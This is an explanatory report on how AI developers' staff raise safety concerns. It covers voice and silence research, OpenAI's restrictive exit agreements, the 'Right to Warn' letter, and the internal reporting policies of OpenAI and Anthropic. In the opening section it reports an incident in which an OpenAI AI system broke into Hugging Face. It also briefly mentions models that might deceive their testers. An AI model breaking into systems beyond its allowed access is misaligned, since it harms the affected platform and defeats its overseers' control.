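# Raising safety concerns at AI developers: how staff are treated and how the climate for speaking up is measured

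## What a speaking-up climate is and why it matters at AI developers

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their models for faults and dangerous abilities before releasing them. The staff who build and test a model tend to learn about its dangers first, and may for a time be the only people who know. A speaking-up climate is the shared expectations in a group of staff about what will happen if they raise a concern or report an error. Those expectations affect whether a danger that one engineer has noticed reaches someone who can act on it.

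The problem is sharpest at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on these companies. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concluded that most of what becomes known about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, by choice, by industry custom or because a rule requires it. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they publish. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. The report also called for more clarity about how much time and access outside testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and what the developer allowed them to disclose.

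If a manager ends a test early or softens its summary, staff are usually the only people in a position to notice at the time. Once a model is public, thousands of outsiders can probe it, and Bommasani and colleagues consider such testing better than the developers' own in scale, diversity and independence. But it mostly examines the model, and much less how the company reached its decisions. Outsiders need the company's consent to get inside and examine those. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), an AI system of OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, and after this OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, six days' access to its offices. METR published a report on the incident from the information it received.

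### Speaking up, silence and neighbouring terms

Speaking up means raising a problem, an error or a danger at work with someone who could act on it. Researchers who study organisations usually call this employee voice. In *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023) reviewed 76 studies of healthcare staff. One influential definition they cite, by the researcher Morrison, describes voice as informal communication that an employee chooses to make in order to improve something. They add that employees have less of a free choice when safety is concerned, because hiding a medical error has ethical, moral and legal consequences. An engineer who keeps quiet about a dangerous model is in a comparable position, at least ethically.

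Silence means withholding a concern out of fear or because speaking up seems useless. Someone who has noticed no problem is not silent in this sense, so a quiet meeting is poor evidence of whether staff are withholding concerns. Lainidi and colleagues point out that the same employee may speak up about some matters and hold back on others, and may even do both in one remark, for example by making a bland comment about behaviour at work instead of complaining about a particular colleague.

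Psychological safety is a shared belief that team members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without being punished. Researchers' current use of the concept goes back to Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of work teams in a manufacturing company, which also introduced a seven-item questionnaire to measure it. It covers some behavior that a speaking-up climate does not, such as asking for help or proposing an odd idea, but it is limited to the team. Engineers may admit errors freely to one another and still expect trouble if they tell an executive that a release should wait. They may also feel completely safe but expect nobody to act on what they report.

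Psychological safety doesn't necessarily make people talk more. *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects* (Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi, 2025) describes a study of software professionals in which psychological safety was more strongly linked to less silence than to more speaking up. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show which causes which, but it suggests that a company that counts only how often people speak could miss a good part of any improvement.

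Safety climate is a broader term for how much priority staff think their organisation gives to safety, especially when it competes with a deadline or a budget. A speaking-up climate is the part of this that relates to raising concerns. The two can differ, so staff may believe that their company spends heavily on safety but that its leaders dislike hearing doubts about a particular product.

Safety culture means the values, assumptions and habits that give rise to such perceptions. Staff may never put some of these into words, such as a habit of changing the test schedule to keep a launch date. A questionnaire can record current perceptions, but culture changes more slowly, and observers have to infer much of it from what people do.

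Researchers do not separate these terms as clearly as the definitions suggest. Among the studies that Lainidi and colleagues reviewed, one from New Zealand measured speaking up with a safety climate survey, one from Iran with a patient safety culture survey, and one from Canada with a teamwork climate survey. The reviewers found no common theory behind the field and could not say which way of measuring is best. Two studies of "speaking up" may therefore have measured rather different things.

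### From a remark in a meeting to external disclosure

Speaking up can range from a passing remark to a statement in the press. Each step along this range involves people further from the work and usually exposes the speaker to more risk. The following example is invented.

An engineer at a frontier developer works on the tests that a new model must pass before release. The company's published safety policy calls for ten days of testing to see whether the model can help someone break into computer systems. Managers bring the release date forward and the testing stops after four days, but the draft safety report describes it as complete.

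The engineer first raises this in the weekly team meeting, as a question to the colleagues who ran the test. Nobody keeps a record and little is at stake. The question may settle the matter. Perhaps another team ran the remaining tests on a nearly identical version of the model, in which case the engineer was mistaken and the discussion took two minutes. Perhaps the test lead agrees and restarts the work. The engineer may also lose nerve and ask only whether everyone is "comfortable with the coverage". A colleague would remember that as speaking up, although the engineer never stated the actual concern.

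Suppose the lead answers that the early results looked fine and the date cannot move, so the engineer writes to the head of testing and attaches the logs. The concern is now in writing and has gone above the team, but most people would still see the message as ordinary work.

If the head of testing does not reply, the engineer can use an internal channel, which is the company's set route for reports, such as a hotline, a named officer or a board committee. A formal report creates a case file that someone has to assess, and the head of testing may discover that a more junior colleague has gone over their head. A safety whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports a safety danger or breach to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Read strictly, this definition could include the engineer's earlier message to the head of testing, but people usually speak of whistleblowing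 only from the formal report onward.

The top of the ladder is external disclosure, which means reporting the concern to a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public. A regulator may have the power to demand the test logs, while a journalist can't demand them but can make the concern public. The engineer's next employer may then learn of it.

The law mostly protects formal reports. Bommasani and colleagues found that whistleblower protections tend to apply only when a report deals with a subject the law covers and follows an established procedure, whether it goes to a company's board or to a government body. Many of the existing protections centred on breaches of law. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of conduct, because a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not have broken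 any law. Under a narrow statute, an engineer's report of such a release could be accurate and serious and still go unprotected. A question raised in a weekly meeting is even less likely to be covered.

Some people take a concern straight to a regulator or a reporter, while others go outside the company after quieter attempts have failed. Inquiries into failures of medical care have found, according to Lainidi and colleagues, that staff's concerns frequently led to no action until a disaster, and that people still regard whistleblowing as the most successful way to deal with long-unsolved problems. Hospitals differ from AI developers in many ways, and inquiries look at places where something went badly wrong. Still, the pattern gives a company good reason to care about how concerns are received in meetings as well as through its hotline. A concern is easiest to settle in a meeting, where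 the people who know the test can answer it briefly, but someone deciding whether to raise it there has little to go on except a sense of how colleagues will react.

### Written policy, actual treatment and what staff expect

A speaking-up climate is how staff expect their company to treat people who raise concerns. It differs from the company's written policy and from how the company actually treats those people. Anyone with a copy can read the policy. Establishing how people were treated takes case records and the accounts of those involved, which may conflict. Finding out what staff expect requires asking them.

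The engineer's company might have an excellent policy. It forbids retaliation, which means harming a worker because they raised a concern, whether by exclusion, dismissal or something in between. Staff can take concerns to an anonymous hotline or a named board member. The engineer read the policy in the first week of the job, but in the meeting is thinking of a colleague who questioned the previous release and moved to another team a month later. The colleague may have asked for the move, but managers can seldom explain such things because personnel matters are confidential, so other staff see the departure without knowing the reasons.

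A chilling effect occurs when staff stay silent because of what they saw happen to a colleague, and it can occur even if the company did nothing wrong. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that when OpenAI dismissed the researchers in October 2026, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had played no part. The researchers warned that others would now hesitate to speak. OpenAI also said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Employees without access to the investigation had little way to check either account, and they could come to expect worse treatment for speaking up whichever account was correct.

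A company can also have a good policy and a poor climate for more ordinary reasons. The policy applies to the whole company, but people base their expectations largely on their own manager, so two teams under the same rules can differ widely. Rules against retaliation work best against acts that leave a record, such as a dismissal or a pay cut, and much less well against dropped invitations or a promotion delayed by a year. A promise of protection also addresses only fear, and an engineer who expects a polite reply and no change has little reason to speak up even when it is safe.

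Some evidence from healthcare suggests that procedures and training are not enough. Lainidi and colleagues report that attempts to get hospital staff to speak up have had disappointing results, which they attribute to a professional and organisational culture that does not support speaking up. This explanation is plausible, but the research they reviewed gives it limited support. Most participants were nurses, and most studies used self-reports from a single point in time, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

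Staff may also speak up freely without a written policy. A young laboratory may have none, but if its founder welcomes bad news, staff may speak freely until the founder leaves. Staff expectations can also be too optimistic. If nobody has yet challenged a release, staff may assume that the company would take a challenge well, and a survey would record a good but untested climate. A favourable survey result is therefore weak evidence of how the company will treat the first person who objects to something it badly wants to do.

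### The employers

AI developers range from young start-ups to companies with several thousand employees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the share registration filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Even if nobody left in that time, more than four in five of its staff had been there for less than two years. Few of them can have seen the company handle many difficult cases, so much of what they expect must come from colleagues' stories, public reports and earlier jobs.

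The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leadership last updated in July 2026, gives roughly 4,500 employees. Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026* gave the same number as the starting point of a plan, first reported in March, to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Either hiring was slow in the spring or the July figure was already old. The planned recruits included sales and product staff as well as researchers, so the total is a poor guide to how many people ever see the result of a safety test.

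Large companies also contain small workplaces. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Google DeepMind's London office is much larger. Fortune (2026) reported around 1,000 staff there in May, and Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, counted 1,200 in December, shortly before a vote on union representation. The union organisers want staff to have the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, which would give them a collective way to object as well as individual ones.

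The start-ups include Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A company can raise that much without a large staff. In a laboratory of a few dozen people, the engineer with the shortened test could hardly report anonymously, because colleagues would know who had seen the logs. Even at a company of 5,000, the engineer would be one of only six possible sources if six people worked on the test.

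## Why staff speak or stay silent

Before raising the shortened test, the engineer has to judge whether speaking up is safe and whether it will change anything. The management researchers Ethan Burris and James Detert call this "voice calculus", according to Greater Good Magazine's *How to make it safe for people to speak up at work* (2023). People weigh the risks of speaking against what they might achieve and how likely they are to achieve it. They may stay silent if speaking up seems either unsafe or futile.

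### Fear and futility

Staff fear consequences including embarrassment, isolation, low performance ratings, lost promotions and dismissal, according to Detert and Burris, as quoted by Melnick (2016) in *How to encourage your team to speak freely*.

Futility, the sense that speaking up is useless, seems to be at least as common a reason for silence as fear. Detert, Burris and Harrison analysed 439 full-time workers' answers to a general US survey. According to the figures quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015), 26% had withheld problems or ideas because raising them seemed pointless and 20% because they feared the consequences. In the same researchers' study of a large multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor. Managers who hear plenty from staff may still be missing information,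 since 42% of the 439 spoke up from time to time but also withheld information when they saw nothing to gain.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) found a different order of reasons in interviews with 40 employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Twelve mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", eleven fear of damaging a relationship they relied on, ten futility, and nine retaliation. Futility comes third partly because the researchers divided fear into several kinds, and the counts differ by only one interviewee from each reason to the next. Both motives were common in both studies, but neither study shows which would dominate at an AI developer. The survey also covered routine problems and suggestions, which are quite different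 from concerns about a dangerous model.

The interviews help explain how the fear works. Few people spoke only of dismissal. They described a sequence in which colleagues come to see someone as a complainer, take later questions as attempts to cause trouble, and stop including that person in discussions. The person then gets less cooperation, does the job less well and becomes easier to exclude. Most of the 34 also believed that colleagues knew of the same problem and were just as uncomfortable raising it, so a whole team may know about a problem that nobody above them has heard about.

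The two reasons for staying silent need different remedies. Staff who fear the consequences need protection, such as a way to report anonymously, a manager they trust, and visible action against anyone who retaliates. Staff who expect no result need a reply by a known date from someone with the authority to change the decision, and examples of earlier concerns that led to a change. An anonymous hotline does little for this second group, and may make matters worse if nobody can write back to the sender.

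Research on employee voice supports treating speaking up and silence separately. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022) reviewed 158 papers and gave particular weight to work by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who combined earlier results and then followed a panel of workers for six months. They found that speaking up depended more on whether people thought they had an impact, while silence depended more on psychological safety. A study of software professionals by Sesari and colleagues had similar results. A company that only makes speaking up safer may therefore reduce silence without getting many more people to volunteer concerns.

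Morrison's earlier review, also called *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), complicates this division. It reports that psychological safety matters more for raising problems than for offering suggestions, and safety reports are nearly always about problems. According to the later review, the standard questionnaires don't cover reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud, so researchers know much more about why people keep an idea for improving a process to themselves than about why they keep quiet about something seriously wrong.

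### Unspoken rules about speaking to superiors

When deciding whether to speak up, people rely on beliefs they take for granted rather than working out the risks each time. Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined these beliefs among employees in *Implicit Voice Theories*. They first conducted interviews at a large company (more than 230, according to Edmondson's account in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*), then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. In two further studies, they built questionnaire measures for five of the beliefs and found that these helped explain silence beyond what other known factors could.

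From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five, and each would give the engineer a reason to wait:

- The boss will identify with whatever an employee criticises. The head of testing may have drawn up the shortened schedule.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before speaking. The engineer has four days of results and no proof that the other six would have shown anything.
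- An employee should not go over the boss's head.
- An employee should not embarrass the boss in front of others, which makes the weekly meeting a bad place for the question.
- Speaking up harms a career.

Only the last of these beliefs is plainly about punishment. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's finding that people often feel no sharp fear, and that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Someone who keeps quiet for this reason may truthfully say in a survey that they are not afraid. People also carry such beliefs from one employer to the next, so a new laboratory with a friendly founder will still hire staff who learned elsewhere not to go over a manager's head. A written promise of protection doesn't address these beliefs. Managers probably help more by asking for doubts that people haven't fully worked out, and thanking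 them in front of others.

### Pressures particular to AI developers

Many AI staff earn a large part of their pay as equity, a share in the company or its profits. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and many people at OpenAI earned more from it than from their salaries. Equity usually vests, meaning it becomes the employee's property, in stages over several years, and staff who leave or are dismissed normally lose the unvested part. Most of OpenAI's staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in late 2025, argued that the prospect of losing large future payouts could deter staff from using even a published whistleblowing policy. This pressure is stronger for a recent recruit with a mortgage and four years of vesting ahead than for an early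 employee who has already sold shares worth millions.

Specialists in testing the most capable models before release also have few places to work, because only a handful of companies train such models. In so small a field, an employer can hear that someone is difficult before they apply. Still, people who left OpenAI after disagreements have done well elsewhere. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024) reports that a group of safety-minded staff left in 2021, and that some of them founded Anthropic while another, Paul Christiano, later led AI safety at a US government institute. They were prominent researchers, and a junior engineer could not count on the same success.

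A foreign worker's right to live in the country may depend on their job. If the employer sponsors their visa, dismissal can give them a limited time to find another sponsor or leave, perhaps with a partner and children whose right to stay depends on the same job. Finding a sponsor is harder when there are few possible employers. This is an inference from how sponsored visas work, not a finding about AI staff, but it suggests that two colleagues with the same evidence and the same manager may face very different risks if they speak up. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for better reporting systems, has gathered insiders' own statements about what holds them back.

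The danger itself may be hard to state. A researcher who thinks that a model could deceive its testers may have a few odd transcripts and an argument that respected colleagues reject, whereas an accountant who finds a false invoice can point to the document and to the law. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that protection for reports about public health might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover others, such as the dangers of highly persuasive AI systems. Where no law forbids the conduct, the researcher has no agreed standard to appeal to, and managers can treat the concern as a difference of opinion. The managers may be right, because many such worries turn out to be mistaken. Edmondson cites a study of US manufacturing and service companies in which psychological safety helped people to speak even when they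 lacked confidence in what they knew.

Some people keep quiet, or keep their criticism inside the company, because they hope to do more good by staying. A safety researcher who stays can argue internally about the next release, while one who has resigned cannot. The labelling that Milliken and colleagues describe gives this reasoning some force, because a person who objects to everything loses the credibility needed for the most important objection. But the same reasoning can justify silence indefinitely, since there is always a more important decision coming. Equity also vests in the meantime, so even the person concerned may not know whether they are keeping quiet to preserve their influence or for the money.

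Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful AI, stayed and argued internally until he left in May 2024. He then said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Outsiders cannot tell what his years of internal argument prevented. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and had given up equity so that he could criticise it.

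### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the two judgements combine. Suppose the engineer would lose $750,000 in unvested equity and $150,000 in pay during a job search if dismissed, for a total of $900,000. The engineer estimates a 5% chance of being dismissed for raising concerns about the shortened test. The expected cost of speaking is therefore 5% of $900,000, or $45,000.

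Now suppose the engineer would give up $200,000 to see the test done properly and thinks a report has a 10% chance of achieving this. The expected benefit is then $20,000. In this simple model, a person speaks only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, so the engineer stays silent.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% of $200,000 = $20,000 | 5% of $900,000 = $45,000 | Silent |
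| Dismissal less likely | 10% of $200,000 = $20,000 | 2% of $900,000 = $18,000 | Speaks, narrowly |
| Report more likely to work | 30% of $200,000 = $60,000 | 5% of $900,000 = $45,000 | Speaks |
| Safer but nearly pointless | 1% of $200,000 = $2,000 | 2% of $900,000 = $18,000 | Silent |
| Report more likely to work, but $2 million of vested equity also at risk | 30% of $200,000 = $60,000 | 5% of $2,900,000 = $145,000 | Silent |

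Protection works in the second row but not in the fourth, where the engineer expects almost nothing to come of the report. The calculation also counts other people's losses only as far as the engineer cares about them, although most of the harm would fall on people outside the company if the model is dangerous.

Milliken and colleagues compare the reasoning they heard to this kind of calculation but warn that it leaves out emotion. They say frightened people more easily recall things that fit their fear, and so overestimate the danger. If fear doubled the engineer's estimate of the risk in the third row to 10%, the expected cost would rise to $90,000 and the engineer would stay silent again, even though the company had not changed.

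### OpenAI's exit agreements

The last row of the table describes an unusual situation. Employees normally keep their vested equity whatever happens next, but OpenAI's contracts put it at risk.

Staff received units that gave them a share in the company's profits, which they could sell only through sales the company organised. The joining papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. Lawyers commonly use that term for a waiver of legal claims, so even a careful reader could have expected the release to contain nothing else.

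The document that leavers then received went further. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that it contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticizing the company for life, and that it prohibited them from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her report. According to the passage of Piper's article that Willison reproduced, a person who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

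The deadline could be much shorter than 60 days, and in two cases that Vox examined the papers expired after seven, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most departing employees signed, but one refused the first version and took legal advice. The company then stopped mentioning cancellation and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling his units. Since only the company organised sales, he could have kept the units but had no way to sell them.

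Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, the day after the first story. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he was embarrassed by it and had not known about it. Four days later Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider reported that they included incorporation papers signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know. The signature shows that Altman had the chance to know about the clause, but he may not have read or remembered it.

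Altman and other executives answered questions at a staff meeting the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May, in a memo seen by CNBC, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. In a statement quoted by Quartz, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of former staff were released. The company kept its ordinary claims to confidentiality.

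If the memo is accurate, OpenAI never carried out the threat against anyone, and Kokotajlo may not have lost the equity he thought he had given up. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because those who signed had to decide based on what was in the papers. Signatories also could not mention the agreement, which hid the reason for their silence. Current staff who noticed that no former colleague criticised the company might therefore have been reassured.

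On 1 July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on investment and company finance, about a formal complaint they had filed there. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises the Washington Post's report, they alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal regulators. They also alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to government payments offered to some whistleblowers. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) quoted their request that the SEC investigate the earlier agreements and review the company's efforts to correct the problems. Some statutes void terms that block reports to regulators.

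OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures (reports for which the law forbids retaliation). It also said it valued rigorous debate about the technology and had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave the letter to the press, sided with the whistleblowers. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes him on an apparent chilling effect, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping staff from going to regulators. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, the first major AI company to do so, and continued to deny that it had ever tried to bar reports to regulators.

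### The "Right to Warn" letter

Between the exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that may be at fault. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

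1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with economic benefits that have already vested.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risks to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about its technology with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
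4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle addresses the threat to equity. The second addresses both reasons for silence, since anonymity reduces the danger to the speaker and an outside recipient makes it harder for managers to suppress the report. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI in February 2024, describes how this might work at an imaginary company. A report goes simultaneously to every board member, a relevant regulator and a technically skilled government body. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing matter quiet.

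The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it would sometimes excuse the release of confidential material. The signatories limited it by saying that staff should first use a proper anonymous process, once one exists, and should never reveal more than they need to. Saunders gives the case of an employee who reports a concern, gets no answer within a 30-day limit, and then speaks to a reporter while disclosing as little as possible. In that case the process has fairly clearly failed. It is harder to judge whether it has failed if the company answers on day 29, at length and in good faith, that it has decided the risk is acceptable. The employee and the company may disagree, and the letter provides no one to decide between them.

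### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A description of how a company trains its models could save a competitor years of work, and Transformer reported that executives fear whistleblower protections would let staff freely release trade secrets. An engineer who warns the public by publishing the details of a security weakness also informs anyone who wants to steal the model. Some test results are dangerous to publish because the clearest proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon is the instructions it produced. Confidentiality can also encourage staff to speak, since they may write more frankly about a model's faults if they do not expect their words to appear in a newspaper.

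Saunders accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting information, but distinguishes trade secrets and other intellectual property, which would help another organisation copy a system, from confidential information, which can mean everything about a company that is not public. Contracts often treat the two as the same. Under so broad a definition, an employee who heard managers say openly that they did not care whether their system treated people fairly could not repeat the remark outside the company, even though it would be of no use to a competitor. In the engineer's case, knowing that a ten-day test stopped after four days would not help anyone build the model. The company may still class this as confidential, even though a regulator would want to know it.

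The conflict is more serious when the evidence is itself sensitive. An engineer who reports inadequate testing can make the claim credible by attaching the logs, but this may expose a method of attack or break a contract. Leaving the logs out is safer, but outsiders then have little to check and the company can reply that the testing was adequate. Because such a report is easier to dismiss, staff feel more strongly that speaking up is futile.

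Letting staff report to someone who can examine secret material without publishing it would be a partial solution. Saunders suggests an independent body with a duty to protect what it receives and enough standing to announce that several people have raised concerns about an issue and that it believes the company is acting irresponsibly. The public would have to take this statement on trust, and the company would find it hard to rebut without releasing the details. The body would also need experts who understand the models but don't depend on the developers for their next job. They may be hard to find because the field has so few employers.

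## What happens to a report inside the company

Most whistleblowers try their employer first. According to 2021 figures in *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), three-quarters of the people who won awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had already raised the matter inside their organisation. So what the engineer with the shortened test can expect from a formal report depends first on the company's own rules. Of the nine AI companies graded in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a policy on reporting AI safety concerns by early June 2026. OpenAI's policy covers almost any kind of concern, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its main safety policy.

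### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is 13 pages long and replaced a three-page version from October 2024. It was still current when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI can use the policy. People employed by an outside firm should normally go to that firm first, unless the concern involves OpenAI's own employees or is an emergency. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires OpenAI to protect them too.

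OpenAI divides concerns into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is a breach of the law or company policy, or a danger to workplace health and safety. It includes fraud, harassment, bypassing security controls and leaking to the media. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include unsafe behaviour by a model, weak protection against a known misuse, gaps in the launch process, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy for its most capable models.

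Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can go to a manager, HR, the legal department, security investigators, or Compliance, the team that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, when the company still used restrictive exit agreements.

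OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives the case to an investigating team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and judges whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and takes them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Except in unusual circumstances, the person who reported gets an update within 30 days, and OpenAI tells them when the case closes. If the case involved retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI may contact them again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

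OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently. It prefers staff to discuss them in the ordinary course of work, on the reasonable ground that judging them takes a lot of context. Staff who are uncomfortable doing so, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts on the subject to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the model is safe. If it finds they aren't, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group. The last is an internal body, and the Future of Life Institute points out that OpenAI's leadership can overrule it. OpenAI doesn't consider this process a formal investigation, and it warns staff that some concerns won't be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

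OpenAI treats failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, but an intentional breach of an AI safety policy as misconduct, so the engineer's report could be handled as either. If managers knew that the policy called for ten days of testing and allowed only four anyway, the report becomes a misconduct case, with an investigator, interviews and an update within 30 days. If they misread the policy, the report goes to a review with no deadline. That review could end as soon as Compliance finds that the right executive knew about the shortened test and approved it. The engineer is unlikely to know at the outset what the managers intended, and the reporting policy does not make clear who decides which process applies.

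A good argument for keeping the routes separate is that most disagreements about safety involve no wrongdoing. If each one led to an investigation, colleagues would come under suspicion for honest judgements and might stop sharing their doubts. But separating the routes also means that some of the most serious reports get the weaker procedure.

The engineer also knows that the draft safety report falsely describes the test as complete, a concern that is harder to match to a category in the company's policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records a survey that asked companies which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly covered: breaches of law, breaches of the company's published safety framework, credible safety concerns that break no particular rule, pressure to compromise on safety, and misleading communications to regulators, evaluators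 or the public. OpenAI selected all but the last. The January 2026 revision of its policy did not add misleading communications to its examples, although a false statement that broke a law would still be misconduct.

OpenAI promises to share a reporter's identity only with the few people who need to know it. It has no access to technical data that could identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, and it can exchange messages with that person without learning who they are. In the European Union, OpenAI also promises not to share a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Staff elsewhere get no such written promise about consent.

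OpenAI "strongly" encourages people to report internally, but they may contact a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or another authority without telling the company first. The policy links to the California Attorney General's hotline. It counts media leaks as misconduct, and only the European appendix acknowledges that the law sometimes protects public disclosure, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. OpenAI had suggested broader protection in its survey answer. Asked about external disclosures, with journalists and civil-society groups given as examples, it chose the option for full protection, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI also still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures.

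### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees and board members could report suspected breaches, as apparently could research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside reporting system, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the Officer went straight to Anthropic's President. Anthropic handled other misconduct under separate, unpublished policies.

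Anthropic has revised the document since then, and the Future of Life Institute used a version from 24 March 2026. Anthropic's wider commitments are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Staff can now choose who receives a report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record of the report and its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

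On paper, a person who reports a concern at Anthropic has a weaker claim to know what happened than the board does. The Institute gave Anthropic zero out of ten both for acknowledging reports within seven days and for giving feedback within three months, and version 3.4 sets no deadline for either. Anthropic may well reply quickly in practice.

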